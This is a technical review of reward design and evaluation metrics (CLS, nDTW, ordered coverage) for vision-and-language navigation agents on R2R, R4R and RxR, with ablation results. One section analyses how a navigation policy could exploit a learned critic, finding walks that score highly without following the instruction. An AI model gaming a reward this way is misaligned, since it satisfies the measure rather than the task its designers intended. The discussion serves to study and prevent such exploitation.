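RCM was meant to make the agent follow the instruction, but its experiments measure path length, distance from the goal, success, oracle success and SPL, none of which compares the agent's walk with the described route. The efficiency of 0.98 after practice suggests that most successful walks stayed close to that route, but on R2R an agent that took the shortest path would do the same.

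We can't tell from the original experiments on R2R whether the matching reward would keep an agent on a route that isn't the shortest. Jain and colleagues introduced R4R, which has winding routes, and the route score CLS only the following year. They also reimplemented the RCM agent for their own comparison of rewards, which the next section covers.

### Learning from wrong routes

RCM's critic trained only on instructions with their correct routes, so it had no examples of a mismatch. Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-modal Discriminative Model for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained a discriminator, a network that separates matching pairs from mismatched ones. They kept each human instruction and made wrong routes for it in three ways:

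- **Substitution:** another route from the same building.
- **Random walks:** a route of the same length that shares the start or the end but leads somewhere else.
- **Reordering:** the same first and last viewpoints, with the ones in between shuffled.

The discriminator computes a similarity between every word and every place on the route. For each word, it takes a weighted average over the places, with most of the weight on the best match. It then averages these word scores, with most of the weight on the lowest. If four words score 3, 3, 3 and −2, the plain mean is 1.75, but this weighted average is −1.9. A laundry room missing from the route could therefore lower the whole score much more than it would under a plain average.

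The model's performance depended heavily on which wrong routes it was trained on. Huang and colleagues measured the AUC, the chance that a matching pair of instruction and route scores higher than a mismatched one (50% is guessing). A model trained only on substituted routes reached 83% against other substituted routes but 64.5% against random walks and reordered routes. They explain that the model can reject a substituted route by checking only its first or last place. Training on all three kinds raised the 64.5% to 72.0%, and training on substituted routes before adding the others raised it to 76.2%.

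They used the discriminator to filter the synthetic instructions from Fried and colleagues, not to reward the agent. Many of these instructions had sensible beginnings and endings but garbled middles. Agents trained only on the top-scoring 1% succeeded in 20.4% of unseen episodes, compared with 15.4% for the bottom 1%. Adding the top 1% to the human data raised success from 32.1% to 35.2%, close to the 36.0% from adding all the synthetic instructions.

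They also copied the discriminator's language and image encoders into a new agent before training it, a warm start. A follow-up, *Transferable Representation Learning in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Huang, Jain and colleagues, 2019), tested this on a reimplemented RCM agent with the goal reward but without the matching reward. It also added a second pretraining task, predicting the next views along a route. The results in unseen buildings were:

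| Warm start | Success | SPL | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 0.327 | 14.8 m |
| Matching instructions with routes | 44.8% | 0.420 | 9.5 m |
| Predicting next views | 33.7% | 0.206 | 18.8 m |
| Both | 46.1% | 0.430 | 9.8 m |

Learning to match before navigation training added 3.7 points, about twice what the matching reward had added in the original RCM. The efficiency of successful walks rose from 0.80 to 0.94. The implementations differ, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two uses. Whether walks got shorter depended on the agent. For the Speaker-Follower agent, which trains by student forcing, the same warm start raised success from 36.0% to 39.1% but lengthened the walks and lowered SPL.

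Huang and colleagues show a few maps on which the warm-started agent often stays closer to the true path and doubles back less, but they report no route score alongside them.

### Rewards for resembling an expert

Wang, Wu and Shen (2020), in *Soft Expert Reward Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, argued that hand-made rewards need careful tuning and may not carry over to other settings. They learned two extra rewards and added them to a goal reward.

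One such reward measures how closely a move resembles the expert's. It uses two small networks that take the view, the words and the chosen move as input and return 128 numbers each. One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained only on expert data to reproduce the first one's output. After training, the two outputs are close on inputs like the expert's and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. A move gets +2 if the difference is below a threshold and −2 otherwise, and a weight of 0.1 reduces this to ±0.2.

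Unlike a label, this reward can accept several moves at the same place. But it measures familiarity, and Wang, Wu and Shen didn't test whether it falls when the view is familiar but the instruction doesn't match it. It also scores each move separately, so an agent that skips half the instruction could still earn +0.2 for every plausible move.

The other reward is based on the agent's own estimate, between 0 and 1, of its progress towards the goal. A supervised loss trains this estimate on the true distances, and the agent receives a tenth of the estimate as a reward at every move. All the agents in the table also trained on synthetic instructions, and the results are for unseen buildings.

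| Rewards added to the goal reward | Success | SPL | Efficiency of successful walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Resemblance to the expert | 52% | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Estimated progress | 53% | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Both | 56% | 0.48 | 0.86 |

The combined gain of 7 points is well beyond chance, but it is measured from a low baseline. That baseline is the researchers' own version of Tan and colleagues' agent, and the original did better, with a success rate of 52%. On the test set, the full method reached 53%, compared with 51% for the original. The researchers also used validation results to decide when to stop training, which gives those results an advantage that the test results don't have.

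Wang, Wu and Shen meant the progress reward to bring the agent to the goal as fast as possible, but successful walks became less direct when they added it. The reward is never negative and the agent receives it at every move, so an extra move near the goal earns a little more. The reward is only 0.1 times the estimate, but it still encourages longer walks. Like the RCM experiments, theirs report no route score, although route scores had been available for a year.

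### Weighting an instruction written afterwards

In the RCM copying method, the program keeps the instruction and looks for a walk that fits it. Φ-Nav, the method in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, does the reverse and fits a generated instruction to the agent's own walk, as an earlier section explained. Its loss is

L = L_expert + λ · L_hindsight

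The first term is the usual loss on the expert's labels. The second is the cross-entropy loss on the agent's own moves, and λ is a score for how well the new instruction fits the walk. The second term has the same form as the loss for copying, with λ in place of the critic's score, and the training uses no reinforcement learning.

The score comes from CLIP, a pretrained network that turns images and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when an image and a text match. The program compares the average of all the camera frames with the whole instruction. It also extracts the landmark nouns, such as "mirror" or "kitchen counter", and finds the best-matching frame for each noun and the best-matching noun for each frame. It averages the match scores over the nouns and over the frames, then combines the two averages. λ is the mean of the overall and landmark scores.

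Human instructions paired with their expert routes scored 0.52 on average, while instructions generated for the agent's own walks scored 0.32. One accurate instruction scored 0.46 because its landmarks were small in the images, and one walk scored 0.22 because it passed nothing distinctive. λ therefore depends partly on how many clear landmarks a walk contains, so even an accurate description of a bare corridor will get a low λ.

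Shuffling the frames of a walk would not change λ, because the formula uses only averages and best matches. The landmark comparison also leaves out words such as "left" and "right". The score can detect an invented landmark, such as a sofa, but it is a poor check on the order of a route or the direction of a turn. The paper lists matching whole sequences as future work.

Adding Φ-Nav to an existing map-based agent raised success in unseen buildings on R2R-CE from 57.2% to 62.6%, and SPL from 0.49 to 0.53. Replacing the score with a fixed weight λ gave 59.1% success at λ = 0.1 and 58.6% at λ = 1.0. Some of the score's 3.5-point advantage over the better fixed weight could come from a better average weight, because most scores lie near 0.3 and the comparison didn't include a fixed weight of 0.3.

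On RxR-CE, where the described routes are often not the shortest, success rose from 54.8% to 55.8% and nDTW from 0.619 to 0.629. The average nDTW of successful walks stayed at 0.83, so these walks followed the route no more closely than before.

### How a policy could exploit the critic

A critic only approximates a person's judgment of whether a walk fits the instruction, so an agent rewarded for a high score may find walks that score well without fitting the instruction. The simulator can't detect this error, although it can measure the distance to the goal exactly.

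The risk depends on how strongly training optimizes the score. A policy gradient optimizes it over thousands of updates. Copying the best of ten walks optimizes it less, because the choice is limited to walks the agent already makes. Φ-Nav uses the score to weight each example after the walk is over, and trains neither the agent nor the instruction writer to raise it. A warm start doesn't use the score during navigation training.

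The discriminator that learned only from substituted routes had a weakness that an agent could exploit. If a critic's score depends mainly on the first and last places, a walk can score well just by starting and ending correctly. In the ring, the shortcut and the described walk both start at viewpoint 0 and stop beside the lift, so such a critic would give them about the same score. Adding that score to the goal reward would then do nothing to keep the agent on the long way round. Nobody checked RCM's critic, which never trained on wrong routes, for this weakness.

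An agent might also raise its score by taking a long route past the things the instruction mentions. The decoder in RCM's critic can attend to any part of the walk, so passing the piano, the sofa and the kitchen could make all three words probable, even with several wrong rooms in between. But if long routes scored best, copying the highest-scoring walks should have made the agent's walks longer. Instead, they became about a fifth shorter on the test set after practice on the training instructions. Wang, Huang and colleagues also capped walks at ten moves, which leaves little room for long detours.

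The critic can also miss the same things as the agent, since both learned from the same demonstrations. The word "mannequins" never occurs in the training instructions, so neither the agent nor the critic could learn its meaning from them, and the critic was unlikely to penalise the agent for missing the mannequins. The problem is worse in new buildings. Huang and colleagues' discriminator gave human instructions in unseen buildings an average score of 0.38, lower than the 0.50 it gave to the often garbled synthetic instructions in the training buildings.

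Wang, Huang and colleagues note that training on the matching reward alone was "not stable", so they kept the goal reward. They don't describe what the agent did. It may have exploited the matching reward, but there is a simpler possible cause. The matching score is always positive and their formula subtracts no baseline, so every sampled walk becomes more probable, including bad ones. The goal reward can be negative, so it can make a bad walk less probable.

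One remedy is to keep training the critic on the agent's latest walks, so that a trick stops working once the agent adopts it. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an earlier method from outside navigation, does this by training a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's while the agent learns. Wang, Wu and Shen trained their expert-resemblance networks separately from the agent to avoid unstable training. RCM's frozen critic also avoids this instability, but it never learns from walks that it wrongly scored highly.

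## Does a reward for keeping to the route work?

RCM's critic had to estimate from words and pictures whether a walk fitted its instruction. If the dataset records the route that the instruction describes, a program can instead compare the agent's path with that route and reward the agent for how closely they match. Jain and colleagues tried this in 2019. To test it, they needed routes on which an agent could reach the goal without following the directions.

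### Joining paths into longer routes

R2R has no such routes, since all its reference routes are shortest paths. Jain and colleagues therefore built R4R, short for Room-for-Room, by joining R2R paths. Their program works as follows:

1. It finds two R2R paths where the second starts within a set distance of the end of the first.
2. If the paths don't meet exactly, it connects them by the shortest path between the two ends.
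3. It joins every instruction for the first path to every instruction for the second. Two paths with three instructions each therefore produce nine joined instructions.

In the unseen validation buildings, the average R4R route is 20.2 m long, while the shortest path from its start to its goal averages 10.1 m. For R2R, both averages are 9.5 m. Recombining R2R instructions produced 233,613 training instructions without any new writing. The 45,162 instructions for unseen buildings are weaker evidence than that many independently written ones would be, because they recombine about 2,300 R2R instructions from the same 11 buildings.

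### Coverage and length

To score how well a walk keeps to its route, Jain and colleagues introduced CLS, which is the product of two numbers. The first is path coverage:

PC = (1/|R|) · Σ e^(−d(r)/3)

The sum runs over the |R| viewpoints of the reference route, and d(r) is the distance in metres from viewpoint r to the nearest place the agent visited. The 3 is the success threshold in metres. A viewpoint the agent visited counts as 1, one it missed by 4 m as 0.26, and one it missed by 8 m as 0.07.

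The second number, the length score, compares the distance walked, p, with the distance E that the agent should have needed for that much coverage. E is PC times the length of the reference route:

LS = E / (E + |E − p|)

In the ring, the shortcut visits only viewpoints 0 and 5. The six viewpoints on the described route then contribute 1, 0.26, 0.07, 0.07, 0.26 and 1, so PC is 0.44. The route is 20 m long, which makes E about 8.9 m. The agent walked 4 m, which is 4.9 m less than E, so LS is 8.9 / (8.9 + 4.9), or 0.65, and CLS is 0.29. Walking the described route gives full coverage at the right length and scores 1.

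| Walk | Success | SPL | CLS | Success + CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, stop | yes | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, stop | yes | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, stop | no | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| stop at 0 | no | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, stop | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

CLS reverses SPL's ranking of the two successful walks and gives credit to the agent that stops one viewpoint early. But it doesn't depend on the order of the visits. In the last row, an agent goes round the ring in the wrong direction and stops 8 m from the goal, yet it gets a perfect CLS because it visits every viewpoint and walks exactly 20 m. Jain and colleagues say that if the reference route contains no cycle, only that route can score 1. The reference route here never visits a viewpoint twice, but the loop in the building still allows another route to score 1.

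If an agent walks farther than E, the formula simplifies to PC² times the route's length divided by the distance walked. An agent that covers the whole route but walks twice its length therefore scores 0.5.

### Two rewards for the same agent

Jain and colleagues rebuilt the RCM agent and trained it with two different rewards. Both versions were trained first with behavioural cloning, then with a mix of policy-gradient and cloning batches in which the share of cloning was gradually reduced.

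The goal-rewarded agent used the original RCM's goal reward. The route-rewarded agent received no reward until it stopped, then received 1 for success plus its CLS.

Without discounting, the goal reward in the ring is the same for the shortcut and the described walk, while the route reward is 1.29 for the shortcut and 2 for the described walk. With a discount of 0.95, the route rewards are 1.22 and 1.55, so the described walk still gets more. Below a discount of about 0.9 it would get less, because the whole reward comes at the end and the described walk is four moves longer.

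The results on R4R in unseen buildings are below, with a random walker and the student-forced Speaker-Follower for comparison.

| Agent | Success | SPL | CLS | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 13.8% | 0.02 | 22.3% | 23.6 m |
| Speaker-Follower | 23.8% | 0.12 | 29.6% | 19.9 m |
| RCM, goal reward | 28.6% | 0.10 | 20.4% | 32.5 m |
| RCM, route reward | 26.1% | 0.08 | 34.6% | 28.5 m |

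Jain and colleagues emphasise that the route reward raised CLS by 14.2 points over the goal reward. But the goal-rewarded agent has a lower CLS than an agent that walks at random, and the student-forced agent, which also had no route reward, is only 5 points behind the route-rewarded one.

The goal-rewarded agent also didn't take shortcuts. It walked 32.5 m on average, over three times the direct distance, and the efficiency of its successful walks was only 0.36. Its low CLS seems to come mostly from this wandering. Working backwards from the averages with the simplified formula gives a path coverage of about 0.57 for the goal-rewarded agent, 0.51 for the random walker and 0.70 for the route-rewarded agent. These estimates are rough because averages don't multiply exactly, but they suggest that the goal-rewarded agent covered more of the route than a random walker and lost that advantage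 by walking farther.

With the route reward, success fell by 2.5 points, though the agent stopped slightly closer to the goal on average (8.08 m away instead of 8.45 m). The pattern was similar in the training buildings, where CLS rose from 40.4% to 55.3% and success fell from 55.5% to 52.6%.

On R2R the two rewards gave similar results, and from R2R alone one would conclude that the choice of reward doesn't matter. In unseen buildings, the goal reward gave 41.1% success and 47.4% CLS, and the route reward gave 40.8% and 50.9%. In seen buildings, CLS was slightly higher with the goal reward.

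### Cutting the instruction short

A high CLS doesn't prove that an agent reads the directions, since many buildings have an obvious way to go. Jain and colleagues therefore tested the trained agents on R4R with only the last five tokens of each instruction (words or punctuation marks), and with no instruction at all. These are the results in unseen buildings:

| Instruction given in the test | Goal reward: success | Goal reward: CLS | Route reward: success | Route reward: CLS |
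|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28.6% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| Last five tokens | 23.4% | 20.4% | 18.9% | 25.3% |
| None | 19.0% | 17.4% | 15.5% | 23.0% |

Removing nearly the whole instruction left the goal-rewarded agent's CLS unchanged, while the route-rewarded agent lost 9.3 points. Jain and colleagues conclude that the route reward makes an agent depend more on the language, and the comparison supports this. An agent that has never encountered a missing instruction might also fail because the input is unfamiliar. To check this, they gave the agents instructions from other routes, and the results were similar to those without any instruction.

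But when neither agent has an instruction, the route-rewarded agent still leads the goal-rewarded agent by 5.6 points, about 40% of its lead with complete instructions. That part of the lead must come from general habits, such as walking less (22.8 m against 34.0 m), while the other 8.6 points depend on the instructions.

The goal-rewarded agent also uses the instruction to find the goal, though it hardly uses it to choose a route. Its success falls by 5.2 points when it gets only five tokens of the instruction and by 9.6 points when it gets none.

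On R2R, the two agents' success rates fell by about the same amount when the instruction was shortened. The agent trained with the goal reward succeeded in unseen buildings 41.1% of the time with the complete instruction, 22.2% with five tokens and 13.0% with no instruction. Five tokens recovered about a third of the loss. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that R2R mostly tests whether an agent recognises where to stop.

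### Reasons for caution

Jain and colleagues used CLS both to reward the agent and to score it. The 14-point gain in CLS therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but a different measure is needed to show that the walks are better. Navigation error improved by only 0.37 m.

The two agents differ in more than the route term. The goal reward gives feedback after every move and includes distance terms, which the route reward lacks. Jain and colleagues tried adding the gain in CLS after each move and noticed no difference, so the timing of the route feedback probably matters little. But they didn't train an agent on success alone, so some of the improvement could come from dropping the distance terms.

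The experiment also does not compare the route reward with RCM's matching reward, because the rebuilt agent had no matching critic, which might have closed some of the gap on R4R.

A route reward needs a reference route for every training instruction. Route-aware labels have the same limit, but RCM's critic doesn't. A route reward also treats the reference as the only right answer, even if the instruction fits two corridors equally well.

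R4R's joined instructions can tell the agent to stop halfway. One example tells it to go out through an exit door and wait, then continues with "Turn around and enter the bedroom", because "wait" came from the end of the first R2R path. On a straight route with nine viewpoints 2.5 m apart, an agent that took this literally and stopped at the fifth would get a CLS of about 0.52 and no success bonus, while finishing would earn 2. The route reward therefore trains the agent to ignore a plain instruction to stop. The agents seem to have learnt to do this, since they walked much farther than the reference route on average.

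Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation*, might avoid the problem by splitting an instruction into short parts. The agent attends to one part at a time, and a small extra network decides when to move on to the next. A misplaced "wait" would then end only its own part instead of the whole walk. People matched each part to its stretch of the route for the training data, which covers R2R but not R4R.

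### A score that depends on order

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, introduced nDTW, which, unlike CLS, takes the order of places into account. Dynamic time warping is an older technique, long used in speech processing, for comparing two sequences that progress at different speeds. It pairs the places on one walk with the places on the other under three rules: the first places form a pair, the last places form a pair, and the pairing never goes backwards on either walk. A place may belong to several pairs. DTW is the smallest total distance over all pairings that obey these rules, and the normalised score is

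nDTW = e^(−DTW / (3 · |R|)),

where |R| and the 3 mean the same as in the CLS formula.

For the shortcut in the ring, the best pairing matches reference viewpoints 0, 1 and 2 with the agent's start and viewpoints 3, 4 and 5 with its end. The distances are 0, 4, 8, 8, 4 and 0 m, which add up to 24 m. The nDTW is exp(−24/18) = 0.26, close to the shortcut's CLS. The agent that went round the wrong way has a perfect CLS but an nDTW of only 0.17.

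Ilharco and colleagues checked nDTW against human judgement. They generated random maps with one blue path and five orange ones, and asked nine people to rank the orange paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to take the blue one. nDTW agreed with the human ranking better than CLS on 162 sets of paths and worse on 46. SDTW, the version that counts only successful walks, agreed better than SPL on 219 sets and worse on 17. The raters saw lines on a map and no instructions, so the study supports nDTW as a measure of similarity between routes but doesn't show whether people would judge a walk against the instructions in the same way. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists both scores among the standard measures.

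### The same comparison in other hands

Ilharco and colleagues also used nDTW as a reward. After each move the agent received the change in nDTW, and if it stopped within 3 m of the goal it received up to 1 more, depending on the remaining distance. The changes add up to the final nDTW minus the starting value, just as the distance terms cancel in the goal reward. In the ring, the undiscounted total reward is 1.13 for the shortcut and 1.86 for the described walk.

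They used their own implementation with Jain and colleagues' settings, so their experiment is a partial replication. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) provide another in *BabyWalk*, where they trained RCM with each of Jain and colleagues' two rewards as baselines for their own agent. They also pretrained these baselines on synthetic instructions. All results in the table are for R4R in unseen buildings. The last column again gives the average nDTW of successful walks.

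| Experiment | Reward | Success | CLS | nDTW of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Goal | 28.6% | 20.4% | not reported |
| Jain and colleagues | Route (CLS) | 26.1% | 34.6% | not reported |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Goal | 28.7% | 33.4% | 0.40 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Route (nDTW) | 28.5% | 35.4% | 0.44 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Goal | 28.7% | 36.3% | 0.46 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Route (CLS) | 24.7% | 39.2% | 0.55 |

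The route reward improved CLS in all three experiments, by 14 points in the first and by 2 to 3 points in the later two. The gains differ almost entirely because the goal-rewarded agents' CLS ranges from 20.4% to 36.3%, although their success rates are practically identical. A plausible reason is that the goal reward depends mainly on where the agent stops and leaves it free to take almost any route there, so small differences between implementations can produce very different routes with the same success rate. Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted 1 for stopping in the wrong place, which Jain and colleagues didn't. The 14-point gain probably overestimates what a route reward usually adds.

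The last column is better evidence for the route reward. In both experiments that allow the calculation, successful walks followed the route more closely with the reward, by 0.04 and 0.09. Zhu and colleagues trained their agent on CLS, not nDTW, so the improvement in their experiment isn't just a result of scoring the agent on the measure it was trained on.

The drop in success is less consistent, at 2.5, 0.2 and 4.0 points. Success barely fell for Ilharco and colleagues' agent, perhaps because their reward is larger the nearer the agent stops to the goal.

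Zhu and colleagues also tested their R4R-trained agents on routes of other lengths. They built R6R and R8R by joining three and four R2R paths. The route-rewarded RCM agent had a higher CLS than the goal-rewarded one, by 6.5 points on R6R and 7.0 on R8R. On the short routes of R2R, its CLS was 9.9 points lower, though it succeeded slightly more often (29.1% against 25.9%). The CLS may have been lower there because the route reward taught the agent to take walks of R4R's usual length, which is too long for R2R. Averaged over the three datasets, SDTW was 10.8% with the route reward and 10.9% with the goal reward.

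### Learning the last part first

BabyWalk, Zhu and colleagues' own agent, combines the route reward with a way to make long instructions easier. A set of grammar rules cuts each instruction into parts, 3.6 on average for R4R, and attaches a sentence that only says to stop or wait to the part before it. The program then estimates which stretch of the reference route belongs to each part by matching objects in the images with objects in the text. Training has two phases:

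1. The agent practises each part separately by student forcing. The program places it where the expert would be at that point and gives it the expert's history.
2. Reinforcement learning with the CLS reward starts from the end of the instruction. In the first round, the expert walks everything except the last part, and the agent does that part alone. In each later round the agent takes over one more part, up to four.

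In the earlier example, the agent would first practise entering the bedroom from a correct position by the sofa, and only later have to find the sofa too.

| Training | Success | CLS | SDTW | nDTW of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24.7% | 27.9% | 11.1% | 0.45 |
| Imitation, then route reward on whole instructions | 25.0% | 45.5% | 13.6% | 0.54 |
| Imitation, then route reward in four rounds | 27.3% | 49.4% | 17.3% | 0.63 |

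Adding reinforcement learning with a route reward to imitation (second row) raised CLS by 17.6 points but did not change success. Successful walks also followed the route more closely on a measure that the agent hadn't trained on. The gradual rounds improved the results in every column, which suggests that a long instruction requires an agent to get too much right before the reward at the end gives it useful feedback.

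BabyWalk wasn't trained with a goal reward for comparison, so part of the 17.6-point gain could come from reinforcement learning with any reward. The RCM baselines make it less likely that this explains the whole gain. RCM trained with the goal reward reached a CLS of 36.3% in the same tests, well below BabyWalk's 45.5%, though the two agents' networks also differ.

Zhu and colleagues trained BabyWalk on R2R alone and tested it on the winding routes of R4R. Its CLS was 51.0%, slightly higher than the 49.4% of the agent trained on R4R. Its success rate was lower, at 21.4% against 27.3%, and so was its SDTW, at 13.8% against 17.3%. An agent that has learnt to carry out one short part of a route after another may not need to see the parts joined in training, at least for keeping near the route.

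### A small gain where routes are shortest

Many later R2R agents use a route reward as one part of their training. *VLN BERT* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts a language-and-vision network pretrained on image captions so that it keeps a running memory of the walk, and trains it with imitation and reinforcement learning together. Its goal reward gives +1 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move, with +2 or −2 at the end.

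Counting moves instead of metres changes the arithmetic, because the terms no longer cancel. An agent could make one long move away from the goal and two short ones back, and be one point better off for the detour. Hong and colleagues noticed that such an agent might learn to take a longer or even circular path, and added two terms to prevent it:

- **Route:** the change in nDTW after each move, plus twice the final nDTW for a successful walk.
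- **Overshoot:** a penalty of up to 2 for coming within 1 m of the goal and then moving away from it.

In the ring, the shortcut and the described walk both earn 3 from the goal reward. The route terms raise the shortcut's total to about 3.7 and the described walk's to about 5.9, so they would matter a good deal on routes like this. But Hong and colleagues tested them on R2R, which has no such routes.

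| Starting network | Added terms | Success | SPL | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | no | 58.3% | 0.525 | 12.6 m |
| OSCAR | yes | 58.7% | 0.534 | 11.9 m |
| PREVALENT | no | 62.2% | 0.557 | 12.9 m |
| PREVALENT | yes | 62.8% | 0.568 | 12.0 m |

With the two networks, the added terms raised success in unseen buildings by 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points, or about 9 and 14 of 2,349 episodes, which is well within chance. The walks also became 0.8 to 0.9 m shorter. Hong and colleagues call the gain slight compared with what the new network contributed. They always added the two terms together, so the overshoot penalty alone could explain the shorter walks, and they report no route score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent kept closer to the route, which it had little room to do on R2R.

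### Similarity is not progress

nDTW has a drawback as a reward for single moves. On the described walk in the ring, each move covers 4 m of the route, but the five moves raise nDTW by 0.03, 0.09, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.20. The first step of the shortcut raises it by 0.13, four times as much as the first correct step. Over the whole walk the described route still earns more, but an agent that learns mainly from immediate rewards would get the wrong signal at viewpoint 0.

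In *MATCH*, Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026) also argue, in general terms, that nDTW measures how well a walk resembles the whole route, not how far along it the agent has come. They replace it with ordered route coverage, which measures progress in metres. The program divides the reference route into cells 0.25 m long and matches the agent's forward steps to cells, one to one and in order. A step counts fully if it ends within 0.5 m of the cell's centre, and beyond that its value falls with distance, reaching zero at 2.5 m. Steps that hit an obstacle or face against the direction of the route don't count. Coverage is the greatest total length that the program can match, so it never goes down.

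If the ring's corridor is a regular hexagon, each correct 4 m move adds about 4 m of coverage, and the shortcut adds none because it runs against the route's direction at both ends.

The system itself has two learned parts. A planner with half a billion parameters reads the instruction and picks a target on a map, and a smaller network, the executor, drives there with individual turns and steps. Reinforcement learning trains both on the same walks. After each of its choices, the planner earns

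(new coverage − distance by which the executor missed the target) / route length,

and at the end of the walk it also earns the sum of success, SPL and nDTW. The final reward alone would hardly separate the two walks in the ring, at about 2.3 for the shortcut and 2.2 for the described walk, because SPL favours the shortcut by 0.8 and nDTW favours the described walk by 0.74. Coverage adds 1 to the described walk and nothing to the shortcut.

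Ye and colleagues removed parts of the reward and measured the result on RxR-CE in unseen buildings:

| Planner's reward | Success | nDTW |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.7% | 70.0% |
| Change in nDTW instead of coverage | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Without the penalty for missed targets | 65.5% | 68.1% |
| Final reward only | 65.1% | 68.0% |
| Without coverage | 62.2% | 65.5% |

Removing coverage lowered success by 5.5 points and nDTW by 4.5, but the penalty for missed targets can explain the drop. With that penalty and no coverage reward, the planner learns to choose targets so close that it can't finish the walk. The third and fourth rows are a better test of coverage, since neither includes the penalty. There, adding coverage to the final reward raised success by 0.4 points and nDTW by 0.1. Coverage seems to help mainly by balancing the penalty, and it does so somewhat better than nDTW, with success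 1.5 points higher and nDTW 0.9 higher. All versions keep nDTW in the final reward, so the table doesn't show how the planner would behave with no reward for following the route.

The whole reinforcement learning stage raised nDTW from 65.1% to 70.0% and success from 61.8% to 67.7%. Some of the rise in nDTW follows from the extra successes. On the same benchmark, *ETP-R1*'s successful walks had an average nDTW of about 83% and its failures about 37%. If MATCH's walks were similar, the 5.9-point rise in success would account for 2.7 of the 4.9 points gained in nDTW. This stage also used the 20% of training episodes that the planner hadn't imitated online, so new data may explain part of the rest.

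One of Ye and colleagues' examples shows the kind of error a route reward should prevent. The instruction describes a route through two narrow passages, but a wider route reaches the same goal. An earlier system with a fixed controller fails to get through the first passage and takes the wider route, which counts as a success. MATCH gets through both passages. Part of this improvement comes from better driving, because the earlier system also tried the described route first.

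The comparison table in *MATCH* also includes DualVLN, a 7-billion-parameter system trained by imitation, without any reward. Its nDTW on RxR-CE is 70.0%, the same as MATCH's, although its success rate is 6.3 points lower. Since failed walks usually score much lower on nDTW than successful ones, DualVLN's walks probably kept at least as close to the described routes as those of MATCH's agent, which was rewarded for keeping to the route.

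## How much do the trained agents rely on the words?

A route score is only indirect evidence that an agent follows directions. Jain and colleagues' route-rewarded agent, for example, kept part of its lead in CLS even without an instruction. A direct test removes or changes the words and measures the effect on the agent's behaviour. Some researchers train a new agent without instructions to see how well it can navigate from habits and pictures alone. Others change the instructions they give to a trained agent to see how much it uses them.

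### Training without an instruction

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, retrained the original R2R network of Anderson and colleagues with parts of its input replaced by zeros. Every version still received its previous move and a list of available moves. They used both teacher forcing and student forcing, so the effect of the instruction can be compared across the two. The table gives success rates in percent.

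| Input | Seen, teacher forcing | Seen, student forcing | Unseen, teacher forcing | Unseen, student forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and images | 27.1 | 38.6 | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Images only | 21.2 | 30.6 | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| Instruction only | 23.0 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 4.1 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

In unseen buildings, the teacher-forced agent scored 3.0 points higher with the instruction than without it, and the student-forced agent scored 8.5 points higher. These gains differ by more than three standard errors if the episodes are independent. Thomason and colleagues suggest that student forcing lets the agent see more of the buildings and train for longer, so it learns better how words relate to views.

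Part of the larger drop probably has another cause, which may be that the student-forced agent needs the instruction to learn when to stop. Student forcing gives a "stop" label only at the goal, which an agent without directions seldom reaches. Without an instruction, the student-forced agent did worse than one that walks in a random direction (16.3%), and without images as well it almost always failed.

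In the training buildings, the student-forced agent succeeded in 30.6% of episodes without ever receiving an instruction, while the teacher-forced agent succeeded in 27.1% with instructions. The student-forced agent must have learnt where routes in those buildings tend to lead, which fits the earlier evidence that student forcing mostly teaches an agent its training buildings.

A teacher-forced agent that had no images got the best score in unseen buildings, 22.1%. Hu and colleagues found something similar with the Speaker-Follower. Images of unfamiliar rooms seem to have hurt these early agents' performance more than they helped it. Each figure probably comes from a single training run, and each student-forcing figure is the best validation score from any point in training, so small differences in the table mean little.

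### Hiding nouns and directions

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind BabyWalk, tested trained agents in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They used a mask marker to replace either all the nouns in the test instructions or all the words from a short list of directions (left, right, back, front, forward and stop). Because removing any words makes an instruction harder to follow, they also masked the same number of randomly chosen words as a control.

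The table shows the relative change in success in unseen buildings. For example, −36% for EnvDrop means that success fell from 49.8% to about 32%.

| Agent | Dataset | Success, full instruction | Nouns hidden | As many random words | Directions hidden | As many random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | R2R | 49.8% | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| FAST | R2R | 63.9% | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
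| VLN BERT | R2R | 53.3% | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| PREVALENT | R2R | 57.1% | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | 40.2% | −48% | −35% | −39% | −14% |
| HAMT | RxR | 52.5% | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |

Every agent did worse with nouns or direction words missing than with random words missing, so all six use both. An R2R instruction has about six nouns and two direction words, so per word, a missing direction hurt performance more than a missing noun. The direction words include "stop", though, so some of the loss may come from stopping in the wrong place rather than from wrong turns.

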